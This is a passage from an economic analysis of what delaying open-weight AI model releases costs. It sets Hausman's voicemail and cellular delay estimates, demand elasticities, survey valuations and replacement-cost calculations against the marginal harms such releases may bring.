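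Leave-one-out credits add up to too much when models depend on each other and have no usable substitute. Suppose a product worth 100 needs both a particular base model and a particular company's further training. Removing either loses the whole 100, so each gets a credit of 100 and the sum is 200. Each credit correctly measures the loss from removing that one contribution, but adding them counts the product twice. When models can replace each other, the credits add up to too little.

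### The argument that someone else will release it anyway

Some people argue that a developer may as well publish a risky model because someone else will soon release an equivalent. This can be true. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release. If the two models are equivalent and the first is already public, the cautious company's release would add almost no harm, as measured by leave-one-out.

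*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, recommends judging an open release by its "marginal risk", the harm it adds to what closed models and existing tools such as web search already make possible. Benefits must be measured the same way. Suppose releasing either of two interchangeable models would bring users 100 units of benefit and let attackers cause 40 units of damage. Once one is public, releasing the other adds neither. The decision to release a model is therefore almost irrelevant when an equivalent is already public, but that is no reason to release it. People who favour delay make a mistake if they discount the benefits because users can turn to another model, but still count all of the harm.

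A large estimate of harm may also cover many models together. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates around 100,000 expected deaths a year if developers publish the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs cause mass harm, compared with a world in which nobody publishes such weights and closed models have strong safeguards. If five interchangeable models of this kind were public, withholding one would have saved nobody, while withholding all five would have saved 100,000 people a year. The Shapley value would assign 20,000 deaths a year to each model, which is not the effect of either decision.

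The claim that another developer would have released a similar model anyway also needs evidence. The response to GPT-2 suggests that one developer's decision can change the chance that others publish. If every developer assumes that the others will release, all of them may publish models that they would have preferred to withhold if the others had done the same.

A model's share of the benefits can differ from its share of the harms when users and attackers have different substitutes. Mint reported that Cursor had told two US congressional committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". The committees' report found no competitive American open-weight alternative at the price and performance that companies wanted. Criminals have little reason to share Cursor's concern. A Chinese model may therefore replace an American one for most attackers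 but not for many American companies.

Researchers' choice of model also varies by country. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) estimates that 37.1 per cent of sampled papers from 2026 with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. This difference is a reason not to assume that a model with similar test scores will suit everyone, though it doesn't prove that either group would find it hard to switch.

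Whether withholding a model does more good than harm can depend on which rival is available. Suppose an American model would bring 100 in benefits and cause 40 in harm. A Chinese rival is already public and is just as useful to every attacker, but gives users only 70 of the 100 in benefits. Withholding the American model loses 30 in benefits and prevents no harm, for a net cost of 30. Now suppose instead that the rival's developer had trained it without the dangerous knowledge, and that it gives users 90 of the 100 in benefits but lets attackers cause only 10 of the 40 in harm. Withholding the American model then loses 10 in benefits and prevents 30 in harm, for a net gain of 20.

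A second, equally capable model can still benefit users by pushing down prices. But attackers may gain little from the extra choice.

### Causal shares and responsibility

Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2 and publish it. The first copy published causes all the damage, which totals 10 million. Leave-one-out assigns each person 0, because the other nine would have published anyway. The Shapley value assigns each 1 million. Sempere prefers the Shapley result, and it does seem wrong to hold none of the ten responsible for damage they caused together. But even if each is responsible for a share, none of them could have prevented any of the damage by waiting.

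How much harm a delay would prevent is a separate question from who is to blame or legally liable. Blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and how careful they were, while liability depends on the law where the harm occurs. A developer who publishes carelessly may deserve blame even if a rival's model would have led to the same damage. Another developer may have taken every reasonable precaution and still have released a model that a criminal needed for an attack. If that criminal breaks into a computer and causes $2,000 in damage, a court may order the criminal to pay all of it, but a delay that stopped the attack would still have prevented $2,000 in harm.

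Kapoor and colleagues want developers to state clearly which safeguards they have put in place and which they leave to the companies that build on their models. This would help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Licence terms can serve a similar purpose but are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it. A prohibition may matter in a lawsuit, but it reduces the harm from a release only if some users obey it. Liability also affects the social cost of a delay by changing what people do. If a rival holds back its own model for fear of a lawsuit, users and attackers both lose a substitute for the delayed model.

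## Valuing lost use from demand curves and surveys

Economists estimate the consumer surplus that people lose during a delay either by studying how purchases change when prices change, or by asking people how much money they would take to go without the product. For language models, the first approach gives a surplus of about half to ten times what users spend, depending on what is assumed about demand at prices nobody has charged. The second approach has produced an estimate of $172 billion a year for American users, but that figure covers all AI chatbots together.

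### Voicemail and mobile phones

The closest precedent is Hausman (1997), *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, which estimated what American consumers lost because regulators delayed voice messaging and cellular telephones for years. Hausman used the economist John Hicks's 1940 idea that a product nobody can buy is equivalent to one priced so high that nobody wants it. Economists call the price at which demand falls to zero the **virtual price**. For the translation company in the earlier example it is $500 a month, and for a whole market it is the price at which the last customer stops buying. A regulator who delays a product in effect sets its price at this level, as Hausman later wrote in NBER's *New Products and Price Indices*. The loss to consumers is the area under the demand curve between the actual price and the virtual price.

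Voice messaging is voicemail that runs in the telephone company's exchange instead of on an answering machine at home. In 1981, AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to offer it as part of ordinary local service. The FCC refused because it was concerned that revenue from local calls would subsidise the new service, and the court order that broke up AT&T then barred the local Bell companies from offering it. Both restrictions ended in 1988, and the companies launched the service in 1990. Hausman puts the delay at five to seven years in one passage and about ten in another.

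Hausman estimated the demand curve by comparing subscriptions and prices in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, when monthly prices ranged from $2.80 to $11. A simple comparison can understate how many customers a high price drives away, because a company may charge more where demand is strong. Hausman therefore predicted each state's price from prices in other states, reasoning that equipment cost about the same everywhere while local demand varied. This nearly doubled the estimated price elasticity, from −0.82 to −1.61. At −1.61, a 1 per cent price rise reduces the number of subscribers by about 1.6 per cent. From this curve he calculated a consumer surplus of $1.27 billion a year in 1994.

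Cellular technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service didn't begin until 1983 because the FCC could not decide whether AT&T, its rivals or both should run it. Hausman used data from the thirty largest metropolitan areas for 1989 to 1993 and found a price elasticity of demand of only −0.51. If the elasticity stays below one (ignoring the minus sign) at every price, total spending rises with price and the area under the demand curve is infinite, so Hausman stopped his calculation at the price of 1985, the first year in his industry data, and got $49.8 billion a year. For 1983 he assumed prices 50 per cent higher, which gave $33.5 billion, or $16.7 billion if demand was also half as strong.

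He puts the total cost of the cellular delay at about $100 billion but does not show his calculation. Over ten years, that averages $10 billion a year, which is less than his lowest estimate for 1983, so he presumably assumed a much smaller market in the early years. He also cites an earlier estimate by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley of $85 billion for a ten-year delay.

These figures cover lost consumer surplus but not the telephone companies' lost profits. Hausman estimated that the subsidy from local calls that the FCC was trying to prevent would have cost consumers less than $100,000, compared with more than $1 billion from the missing service. He had testified for the local telephone companies in a later FCC proceeding, and he argues in much of his paper for regulating them less.

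### What two critics made of the numbers

The journal published comments by the economists Ariel Pakes and Gregory Rosston with the paper. Pakes accepted the rough size of the losses but distrusted the method. Most demand studies estimate the effect of a small price change. Valuing a new product requires the whole demand curve up to the virtual price, including prices no customer has ever faced. At those prices, the estimate depends mostly on the curve the economist has assumed. Pakes also objected that the voicemail study has no data on answering machines, the main substitute, and uses time trends as a proxy for their falling price. He added that prices in other states might reflect nationwide changes in demand as well as costs.

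Pakes was persuaded by a simpler calculation in the same paper. Hausman had computed a lower bound by replacing his demand curve with a straight line that touches it at the average price. This gave $480 million a year for voice messaging and $24.2 billion for cellular service. The average price of voice messaging was $8 a month, and the line reaches zero demand at $13. Pakes found it hard to imagine that the keenest customer would not pay $5 extra for a service that never runs out of batteries. He applied the same test to mobile phones, for which Hausman gives a virtual price (the price at which demand reaches zero) of $97 a month. That figure looks like a mistake, because the arithmetic that produced $13 for voice messaging gives about $145 when applied to the average mobile bill of $48.84, and $97 is roughly the difference between the two. The $24.2 billion estimate is consistent with $145,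 and it is still easy to believe that some businesspeople would have paid that much.

Rosston, then deputy chief economist of the FCC, objected to Hausman's assumption that an earlier decision would have produced the same industry, only sooner and at somewhat higher prices. The FCC's first plans, in 1974 and 1975, would have given each area's frequencies to a single operator, so an earlier launch might have meant a monopoly, whereas the delayed one brought two competitors to each city. Rosston also thought a 50 per cent price increase was far too small for the early years, because a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. He suggested that the FCC may have withheld voicemail to press the telephone companies into opening their networks to competitors, which could have been worth more to consumers than voicemail.

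Hausman replied only in footnotes. He answered the last suggestion by saying that consumers are "the ultimate pawns in the regulatory game". This is a fair complaint about who bore the losses from the FCC's strategy, but it does not show that those losses exceeded the possible gains. He did not answer the point about monopoly, which is more damaging to the $100 billion figure.

### From spending to surplus

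Hausman's approach reduces to two short formulas if demand does not depend on income. Let ε be the elasticity, written as a positive number. If the elasticity is the same at every price and greater than one,

surplus = spending / (ε − 1)

If demand is instead a straight line,

surplus = spending / (2ε)

The second formula gives the area of the triangle between a straight-line demand curve and the price. The triangle's width is the quantity sold, and its height is the price divided by ε, which is how much the price can rise before the last customer leaves. For voice messaging, 16 million subscribers paying $8 a month spend $1.54 billion a year, and dividing by 2 × 1.61 gives the published $480 million. The first formula gives $2.5 billion for the same spending, about twice Hausman's $1.27 billion. Part of the gap may arise because his figure is for 1994, when the service was newer, while the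 16 million subscribers are from 1996.

The best-known estimate for language models is close to the point where the first formula breaks down. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found short-run elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. At 1.1, the two formulas give these results:

| Elasticity | Surplus per $1 spent, constant elasticity | Surplus per $1 spent, straight line | Ratio |
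| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.61 (voice messaging) | $1.64 | $0.31 | 5 |
| 1.1 (language models) | $10.00 | $0.45 | 22 |
| 0.51 (cellular service) | No finite value | $0.98 | None |

If customers spend $10 million a month on a hosted open-weight model, their monthly surplus is $100 million on a constant-elasticity demand curve and $4.5 million on a straight-line one. Both curves fit the same data because they have the same height and slope at today's price, but they imply different levels of use at much higher prices. On the straight line, all use stops when the price reaches 1.9 times today's. On the constant-elasticity curve, 8 per cent of use remains at ten times today's price and 0.6 per cent at a hundred times. The few customers who would pay these prices account for most of the surplus on that curve, because each gains so much from paying only today's price. Half of the $100 million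 comes from use that would supposedly continue at more than 1,000 times today's price.

Demirer and colleagues report that closed models cost roughly ten times as much as similar open-weight ones, so nobody would pay 1,000 times today's price for an open-weight model. If all use stops at ten times today's price, the constant-elasticity surplus drops from $10 to about $2.06 per dollar spent. Most of the 22-fold difference therefore comes from ignoring substitutes.

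### What the estimate of 1.1 measures

Demirer and colleagues used daily data from OpenRouter to compare hosts that offer the same open-weight model at different prices, which holds quality constant because the weights are identical. But a customer who switches to a cheaper host is still using the same model, so the elasticity mainly measures how easily one host can replace another. Applying Hausman's formula to this elasticity would give a value for the loss of a single host equal to ten times what that host's customers spend, which cannot be right if another company offers the same model at a similar price.

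If every host raised its price together, customers would have fewer alternatives and would cut their use by less. Demirer and colleagues say that the elasticity of total demand is substantially smaller than their estimate of 1.11, so it is probably below one, where the constant-elasticity formula gives no finite answer, as with mobile phones. Their estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95 per cent range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Across that range, the surplus goes from infinite down to about twice spending. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers.

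Other evidence also suggests that total demand responds weakly to price. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that a model that costs 10 per cent less gets only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate is surely too low, because it compares different models, and the better ones tend to be both expensive and popular. Demirer and colleagues' estimate likewise falls to 0.55, half their preferred figure, when they don't adjust for differences between models.

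More recent spending data suggest that the elasticity is below one, meaning that a lower price leads to lower spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the average price American businesses pay for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September. In August, the top 1 per cent of spenders cut their spending per employee by almost 10 per cent. However, businesses were also moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no seller changes its prices.

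*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk 2026), a student paper at New York University, comes closest to the study one would want. It followed 53 models for 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk combined each developer's models into up to three products: flagship, balanced and cheap. The average elasticity of demand for such a product was 0.78. The size of the total market can't be determined from OpenRouter's data, and assuming a smaller one raises the elasticity to 1.10. The constant-elasticity formula gives an infinite value at 0.78 and ten times spending at 1.10.

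Lisk's more robust finding is that users switch more readily between products in the same group, open or proprietary, than between groups. When one product's price rises by 1 per cent, use of another product in its group rises by 0.126 per cent on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by only 0.008 per cent. If this also holds when a model is unavailable, people waiting for one delayed open-weight model will mostly use another open one, but a rule that delays all of them will leave many users without what they consider a good replacement. A product's measured price also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within it, a weakness Lisk tries to correct for statistically.

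Demirer and colleagues also found that most major model releases on OpenRouter did not visibly change the rapid upward trend in total use, with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 as the exception. Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly took users from older Sonnet models. All of these are closed models, and users who switch may still gain a good deal from better answers. But the pattern fits the view that when one model is delayed, people mostly lose the difference in value between that model and the one they already use.

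Spending is also a poor starting point for open weights in particular, because a laboratory that runs a model on its own chips does not pay a hosting company. Its use adds nothing to the spending that the formulas multiply, even if the laboratory gains more than any paying customer.

### Asking people what they would accept

Surveys can estimate the value of products that people get for free. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who use generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. The question named ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers traced a demand curve by comparing how many people refused at each amount.

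The survey ran in July 2025, with 1,491 usable answers, and again in March 2026, with 1,908. The national total is the average compensation multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean compensation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

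The paper also gives the July 2025 median as $2.27. A third survey, of 2,000 participants in July 2026, raised the total to $183 billion, 58 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth since then came from new users.

The mean is far above the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In an earlier round of offers, reported in slides from a talk at Ivey Business School, about half of users turned down $3, 42 per cent turned down $20, 28 per cent turned down $150, and 12 per cent turned down $400. Joining the listed points with straight lines gives an average of $98. About half of that average comes from the range between $150 and $400, where fewer than 30 per cent of users turned down the offer.

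The median describes the typical user, who would accept the price of a lunch to give up AI for a month. The mean is the right figure for a national total, because the total is the sum of everyone's losses. But the mean depends on answers at the top of the scale, which is the problem Pakes saw in Hausman's curves. In March 2026, 12 per cent of participants refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above that amount, which is why they call their estimate conservative. If those participants had all required $1,000, the mean would have risen by $60 a month and the national total by $83 billion.

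There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. Nobody in these surveys had to give up AI or stood to receive any money, so some people may have refused a hypothetical $500 that they would have accepted if the offer were real. According to slides published by ESCoE (2025), a British centre for economic statistics, some of the same researchers had attached real consequences to participants' choices in earlier experiments. The survey participants also came from an online survey platform, so they may be keener on digital tools than most AI users.

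The wording of the survey question also matters, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably asked about giving AI up, since their participants already had it. But people waiting for a delayed model don't have it yet. The amount they would pay to get it sooner is closer to the usual definition of consumer surplus, and is probably smaller.

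### How to value open weights themselves

The $172 billion is the value of having AI tools compared with having none. Delaying an open-weight model does not take away ChatGPT, so multiplying the $172 billion by the length of the delay, or by open models' share of use, would be a mistake. The survey results hint that one missing tool might matter little. Participants used 2.6 AI products on average, and those who used more products did not value AI significantly more once the researchers allowed for other differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this may be because the average user can easily replace one tool with another.

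A survey about open weights would ask more narrowly how much people would need to be paid to wait three months for a particular model if they could still use every other model, open or closed. Randomly chosen groups would consider different losses, to match the three kinds of delay. The first group would lose a single new model, the second all new open-weight models, and the third every open-weight model. A fourth group would keep the first group's model through its developer's API and lose only the weights. The difference between the first and fourth groups' answers would show how much of the loss hosted access prevents.

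Most users of an app built on an open-weight model don't know which model it uses, so the participants would have to be the people who choose models for hosting companies, software firms, hospitals and laboratories, as well as individuals who run models at home. Since a few users may account for most of the value, the study would need many heavy users and offers far above $500. The researchers would also need to know how many organisations of each kind use open weights, which they can't learn from download counts.

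Survey answers would be more believable if they had real consequences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of providing it bought the subscription at that cost, and the rest got nothing. Because a bid determines whether a person buys but not the price, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the subscription is worth to them. A developer that had already decided to publish a model could sell access to the weights a few weeks early in the same way. The bids would directly measure what those weeks are worth to the people who would otherwise wait.

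A demand study could cover many more users. It would follow hosted models, open and closed, and describe each by features such as ability, size, speed and whether the weights are public. Pakes recommended this approach over Hausman's because it can predict demand for a product that nobody sells yet, whereas Hausman's can value a delay only after it has ended. Hosts could offer random discounts to supply the price changes that Lisk could not find. Demirer and colleagues write that the ideal way to measure substitution would be to give a random subset of users access to a model. A staged release by lottery would come close, and researchers could compare what users with access do with what those still waiting do. They would still need the survey for people who download weights and run them privately, because hosts have no record of that use.

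## Valuing lost use from market prices and substitutes

Market prices offer a third way to value lost use. This method multiplies the price difference between each model and its closest substitute by the amount the model is used. Nagle and Yue applied it to open-weight models in 2025. They estimated that users of closed models could have saved $24.8 billion a year by switching to better and cheaper open-weight models that were already public. They also estimated that users of open-weight models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if those models had been unavailable and they had switched to closed ones.

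The first amount is the **unrealised savings** and the second is the **replacement cost**. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* reports only the larger amount, but the smaller one is much closer to the loss from withholding a model.

### Matching each closed model with an open one

Nagle and Yue collected daily data from OpenRouter for May to September 2025. They recorded each model's token count and the price each host charged, and used the lowest price above zero. Open-weight models handled about 20 per cent of the tokens but brought in only about 4 per cent of the revenue, because they cost roughly a sixth as much as closed models. Average prices over the summer differed even more, at $0.23 per million tokens for open-weight models and $1.86 for closed models, a gap of 87 per cent.

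They then added each model's scores on four tests: GPQA, the science test; MMLU Pro, which covers 14 subjects from law to physics; LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming problems; and LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The same model often has a different name on each site, so the researchers matched names partly by hand and partly with software, and personally checked the most heavily used models.

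For each of 14 weeks from June to August, the study compared every closed model in use with open-weight models to find any that scored higher on a given test and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users. Averaged over the four tests, 92 per cent of closed models had a higher-scoring and cheaper open alternative, and those closed models handled 79 per cent of all closed-model tokens.

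When the search found a rival, the saving was

saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price)

Often several open-weight models qualified, so Nagle and Yue calculated the saving under three different rules for choosing among them.

| Rule | Open-weight model chosen | Average fall in price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best performance | The one with the highest score | 66% |
| Best value | The one with the best ratio of price to score | 71% |
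| Lowest price | The cheapest one that still scores higher | 75% |

These percentages are averages over the four tests, and the results for single tests vary more. Nagle and Yue then used 57.4, 70.6 and 80.0 per cent as their low, middle and high rates. OpenRouter's customers were spending about $182 million a year, so at the middle rate they could have saved $128 million.

### From OpenRouter to the whole market

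OpenRouter handled at most about 1 per cent of the market, so the headline figure depends heavily on the estimate for the other 99 per cent. Nagle and Yue started from a survey-based estimate by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Menlo estimated that spending on model APIs was $8.4 billion, up from $3.5 billion about six months earlier. Nagle and Yue treated the $3.5 billion as the total for 2024 and the $8.4 billion as the total for the first half of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to those two totals, which gives $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025 and $35.1 billion for the year. Multiplying that by 70.6 per cent gives the $24.8 billion.

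Fitting a straight line to the same two totals instead would reduce the market to $21.2 billion and the savings to $15 billion. Nagle and Yue also estimated the market from two other starting points, getting $42.7 billion from Google's published token counts and $60.4 billion from estimates of OpenAI's API revenue. Their full range for the savings, $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, combines the low rate with the smallest market from the three starting points and the high rate with the largest.

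Even the smallest of the three was probably much too large. Menlo Ventures did not describe the $8.4 billion as a half-year total, and Demirer and colleagues read it as the level that spending had reached by the middle of the year. In December, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, published the same firm's estimate for the whole of 2025, which was $12.5 billion. Spending can hardly have been $8.4 billion in the first half and only $4.1 billion in the second if the market was growing as fast as everyone reported. The lower total changes both results:

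| Size of the 2025 market | Unrealised savings per year | Replacement cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $35.1 billion, extrapolated from mid-year | $20.1–28.1 billion | $350 million–$1.23 billion |
| $12.5 billion, estimated in December | $7.2–10.0 billion | $125–440 million |

The $12.5 billion total may omit much of what people pay to use open weights. Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 decision-makers, all at American companies, and left out spending on services that run models for customers, including Fireworks, a host of open-weight models. In the same survey, open-weight models had 11 per cent of the market, about half their share of tokens on OpenRouter. Scaling up from OpenRouter assumes that its customers are typical, but they appear to use open-weight models more than large American companies do.

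### What users would pay if open models vanished

To find the replacement cost, Nagle and Yue matched each open-weight model in use to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. If all users had switched to those closed models, total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, depending on the test and the matching rule. Applying those percentages to $35.1 billion gives the published range.

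Open-weight models accounted for about 4 per cent of spending, so an increase of 1.0 to 3.5 per cent in total spending means their users would have paid roughly 25 to 85 per cent more. Closed models cost six times as much on average, but that average includes the most expensive models on the market. Someone using a small open-weight model would switch to a cheap closed one, such as a model in Google's Gemini Flash Lite series.

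Cheap closed models also weaken the larger estimate. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some users of expensive closed models could save money by switching to newer closed ones, so part of the $24.8 billion doesn't depend on open weights.

The replacement cost is closer to the loss from withholding than the unrealised savings are, because it counts people who use open-weight models rather than people who could have used one and didn't. If Alibaba had withheld Qwen 235B, a company that was going to stay with GPT-4.1 anyway would have lost nothing. A delay reduces savings only for customers who would have switched to the new model.

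The replacement cost applies when no open-weight models are available, so it overstates what most users would pay if only one developer delayed a release.

The replacement cost also differs from lost welfare. For the translation company in the earlier example, the replacement cost is $150 a month, the difference between the two models' prices, but the company loses $200 a month and society loses $130.

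The method also assumes that people would buy just as many tokens at the higher price. Suppose a museum spends $100 a month on an open-weight model to label old photographs, and a closed model would cost $600. If the labels are worth only $250 a month to the museum, it will stop the work. It then loses $150 a month, which is less than the $500 difference in price between the models.

Other omissions make the published figure too low. OpenRouter has no record of the models that people run on their own computers, so the data exclude users such as a hospital that must keep patient records in-house. Nagle and Yue also excluded fine-tuned models and assumed that closed models' prices would stay the same, although providers might charge more without open competitors. They left out what other developers and researchers learn from published models. Nagle and Yue think these indirect benefits could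 be larger than the savings they measured, but nobody has estimated their value.

### Why so many users paid more

In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30 per cent in Demirer and colleagues' data. In a statistical comparison, Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. Either closed models had advantages that the tests didn't measure, or many customers were making a mistake.

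How much of the $24.8 billion users could really have saved depends on whether they chose closed models for good reasons or by mistake. A well-informed customer who pays $2.00 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 when Qwen costs $0.18 must think GPT-4.1 is worth at least $1.82 more. If every customer was well informed, nobody would have gained by switching, and the $24.8 billion would be a minimum estimate of what closed models' unmeasured advantages were worth to them. If every customer was mistaken, they could have saved the whole amount. Nagle and Yue could not separate the two explanations. The reasons they suggest include sound ones, such as having an established company to hold liable, and misconceptions, such as the belief that using an open-weight model exposes a company's data to the public.

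Some of the unmeasured advantages were real. One customer told Menlo Ventures that it had begun with Llama and DeepSeek but now used only closed models, because the open ones had not kept up. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, many of the most impressive improvements in closed models don't show up on public tests. Demirer and colleagues found that models with similar intelligence scores were often the top choice for different tasks, which suggests that a single score leaves out differences customers care about.

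Switching also costs money, and Eastwood notes that the $25 billion estimate doesn't subtract this. A company that uses a billion tokens a month would save $1,820 a month by moving from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. If its engineers need $20,000 worth of time to rewrite and test their software, the company would take eleven months to recover the cost, and by then it may want to switch again.

Token prices can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, compared the cost of running several models through one large set of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model, and the whole set of tests cost only 29 per cent less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nagle and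 Yue assumed that a job takes the same number of tokens after a switch to an open-weight model, so they overstated the savings wherever the open-weight model uses more.

Habit probably mattered as well, and buyers who never try an alternative can't know whether the expensive model is worth its higher price. Only 11 per cent of the technical leaders whom Menlo Ventures surveyed in mid-2025 had changed vendors in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor.

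### What changed in 2026

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has risen sharply since late 2025, when *State of AI* put it at about a third and described roughly 30 per cent as an equilibrium. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent of tokens in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. The other 77 per cent includes closed models from smaller developers, so it is an upper limit on the open-weight share. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts Chinese open models alone at more than half.

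Business customers of the cloud company Vercel also moved towards open-weight models. Vercel runs a service that, like OpenRouter, passes requests on to many models. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 11 per cent in April to 36 per cent in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The July figure covers only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the full share was probably higher. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share reached 62 per cent on 22 August.

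Spending shifted much less. In July, open-weight models cost about a seventh as much as leading closed models and accounted for only 8.6 per cent of spending on Vercel's service. Anthropic alone received 65 per cent of spending for 30 per cent of the tokens. Switching models there takes one line of code, so customers who still pay Anthropic's prices presumably get extra value from its models. This supports the view that closed models have real advantages for demanding work, though companies must still test a new model before they rely on it.

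Total use also grew. On OpenRouter, the closed models of the four American companies handled nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, even though their share fell sharply. Use of all other models grew about sixteenfold. Much of this growth must therefore be new use rather than switching. Some of that new use, like the museum's photograph labels, is worth less than it would cost to replace, so it would disappear if only closed models were available at closed-model prices.

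No published total for 2026 covers quite the same market as the 2025 estimates. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* gives $100 billion to $135 billion a year worldwide as of May, but this counts all of AI companies' revenue, which includes much more than API access. Spending through OpenRouter gives a rough indication of growth. Asplund puts OpenRouter's own revenue at $140 million a year in July. If nearly all of that came from its fee of about 5.5 per cent, customers were spending around $2.5 billion a year through the site, about fourteen times as much as in 2025.

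Nobody has rerun the replacement-cost calculation on 2026 data, but simple arithmetic shows how sensitive it is to the open share. Let s be the open-weight share of tokens and a the price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one. Let k be the extra cost of replacing one open-weight token, also relative to the average closed price. Then

replacement cost as a share of total spending = s × k / (s × a + 1 − s)

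With s at 20 per cent and a at one-sixth, the published range of 1.0 to 3.5 per cent implies that k is between 0.04 and 0.15. The figures below keep a and k constant and change only the share. The dollar amounts assume total spending of $12.5 billion a year.

| Open-weight share of tokens | Replacement cost, share of spending | Replacement cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.0–3.5% | $0.13–0.44 billion |
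| 36% | 2.1–7.5% | $0.27–0.94 billion |
| 50% | 3.6–12.5% | $0.45–1.56 billion |
| 62% | 5.3–18.7% | $0.67–2.34 billion |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for 2026. The cost rises faster than the share because, when more of the tokens are cheap, each dollar of spending buys more tokens that need replacing. With the $35.1 billion market figure, every dollar amount would be 2.8 times as large.

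The value of k is the weakest part of this calculation because it depends on which closed model people would accept instead. In July, DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of the tokens on Vercel's service at a sixteenth of the average price. If OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, at a sixth of the average price, were good enough for all V4 Flash users, switching to it would raise total spending by about 2 per cent. If they all needed Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, at just over two-thirds of the average price, spending would rise by about 12 per cent.

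For a single delayed model, the substitutes should include other open-weight models. Taboga's test costs allow such a comparison for Kimi K3 at its launch in July 2026. The cheapest model that scored higher overall than K3 was GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost 41 per cent more for the same tests. If Moonshot had withheld K3 completely, a customer who cares only about ability and cost would therefore have lost at most 41 cents for each dollar of planned spending on it. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored somewhat lower than K3 and cost 71 per cent less. Customers who found it almost as good would have lost much less than 41 cents, but those who needed to run K3 themselves could have lost more.

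## Competition: effects on rivals' prices, profits and investment

A delayed release can also hurt people who would never have used the delayed model. Once the weights are public, competition among hosts pushes the model's price toward the cost of computing, and developers of closed models have to charge less or offer more to keep customers who could switch. A delay postpones both effects. The loss to society depends on how far prices would have fallen, how much of that fall is only a transfer from sellers to buyers, and whether lower profits would have stopped anyone from building the next model.

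### How open weights put pressure on prices

Many companies compete to host open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, and most of the newcomers offered open-weight models. By then, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models were available only from their developer. Prices changed in 10.5 per cent of usage-weighted weekly observations for open-weight models, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed ones.

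But publishing the weights doesn't guarantee this competition. Another 137 open-weight models had only one host, and when several companies hosted the same model, their prices often differed widely, partly because faster service costs more. Few companies can host a model as large as Kimi K3. Delaying a very large or little-used model therefore postpones a smaller fall in price than it would if many companies competed to host the model.

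The effect on closed developers is harder to see. The Toulouse School of Economics article *How should AI be priced?* (2026) describes a theoretical model of a closed developer facing a cheap open-weight rival. In the model, users who gain little from AI switch to the rival, and those who gain most stay. The developer's best response is to cut prices for the users in between, so even in theory not everyone pays less.

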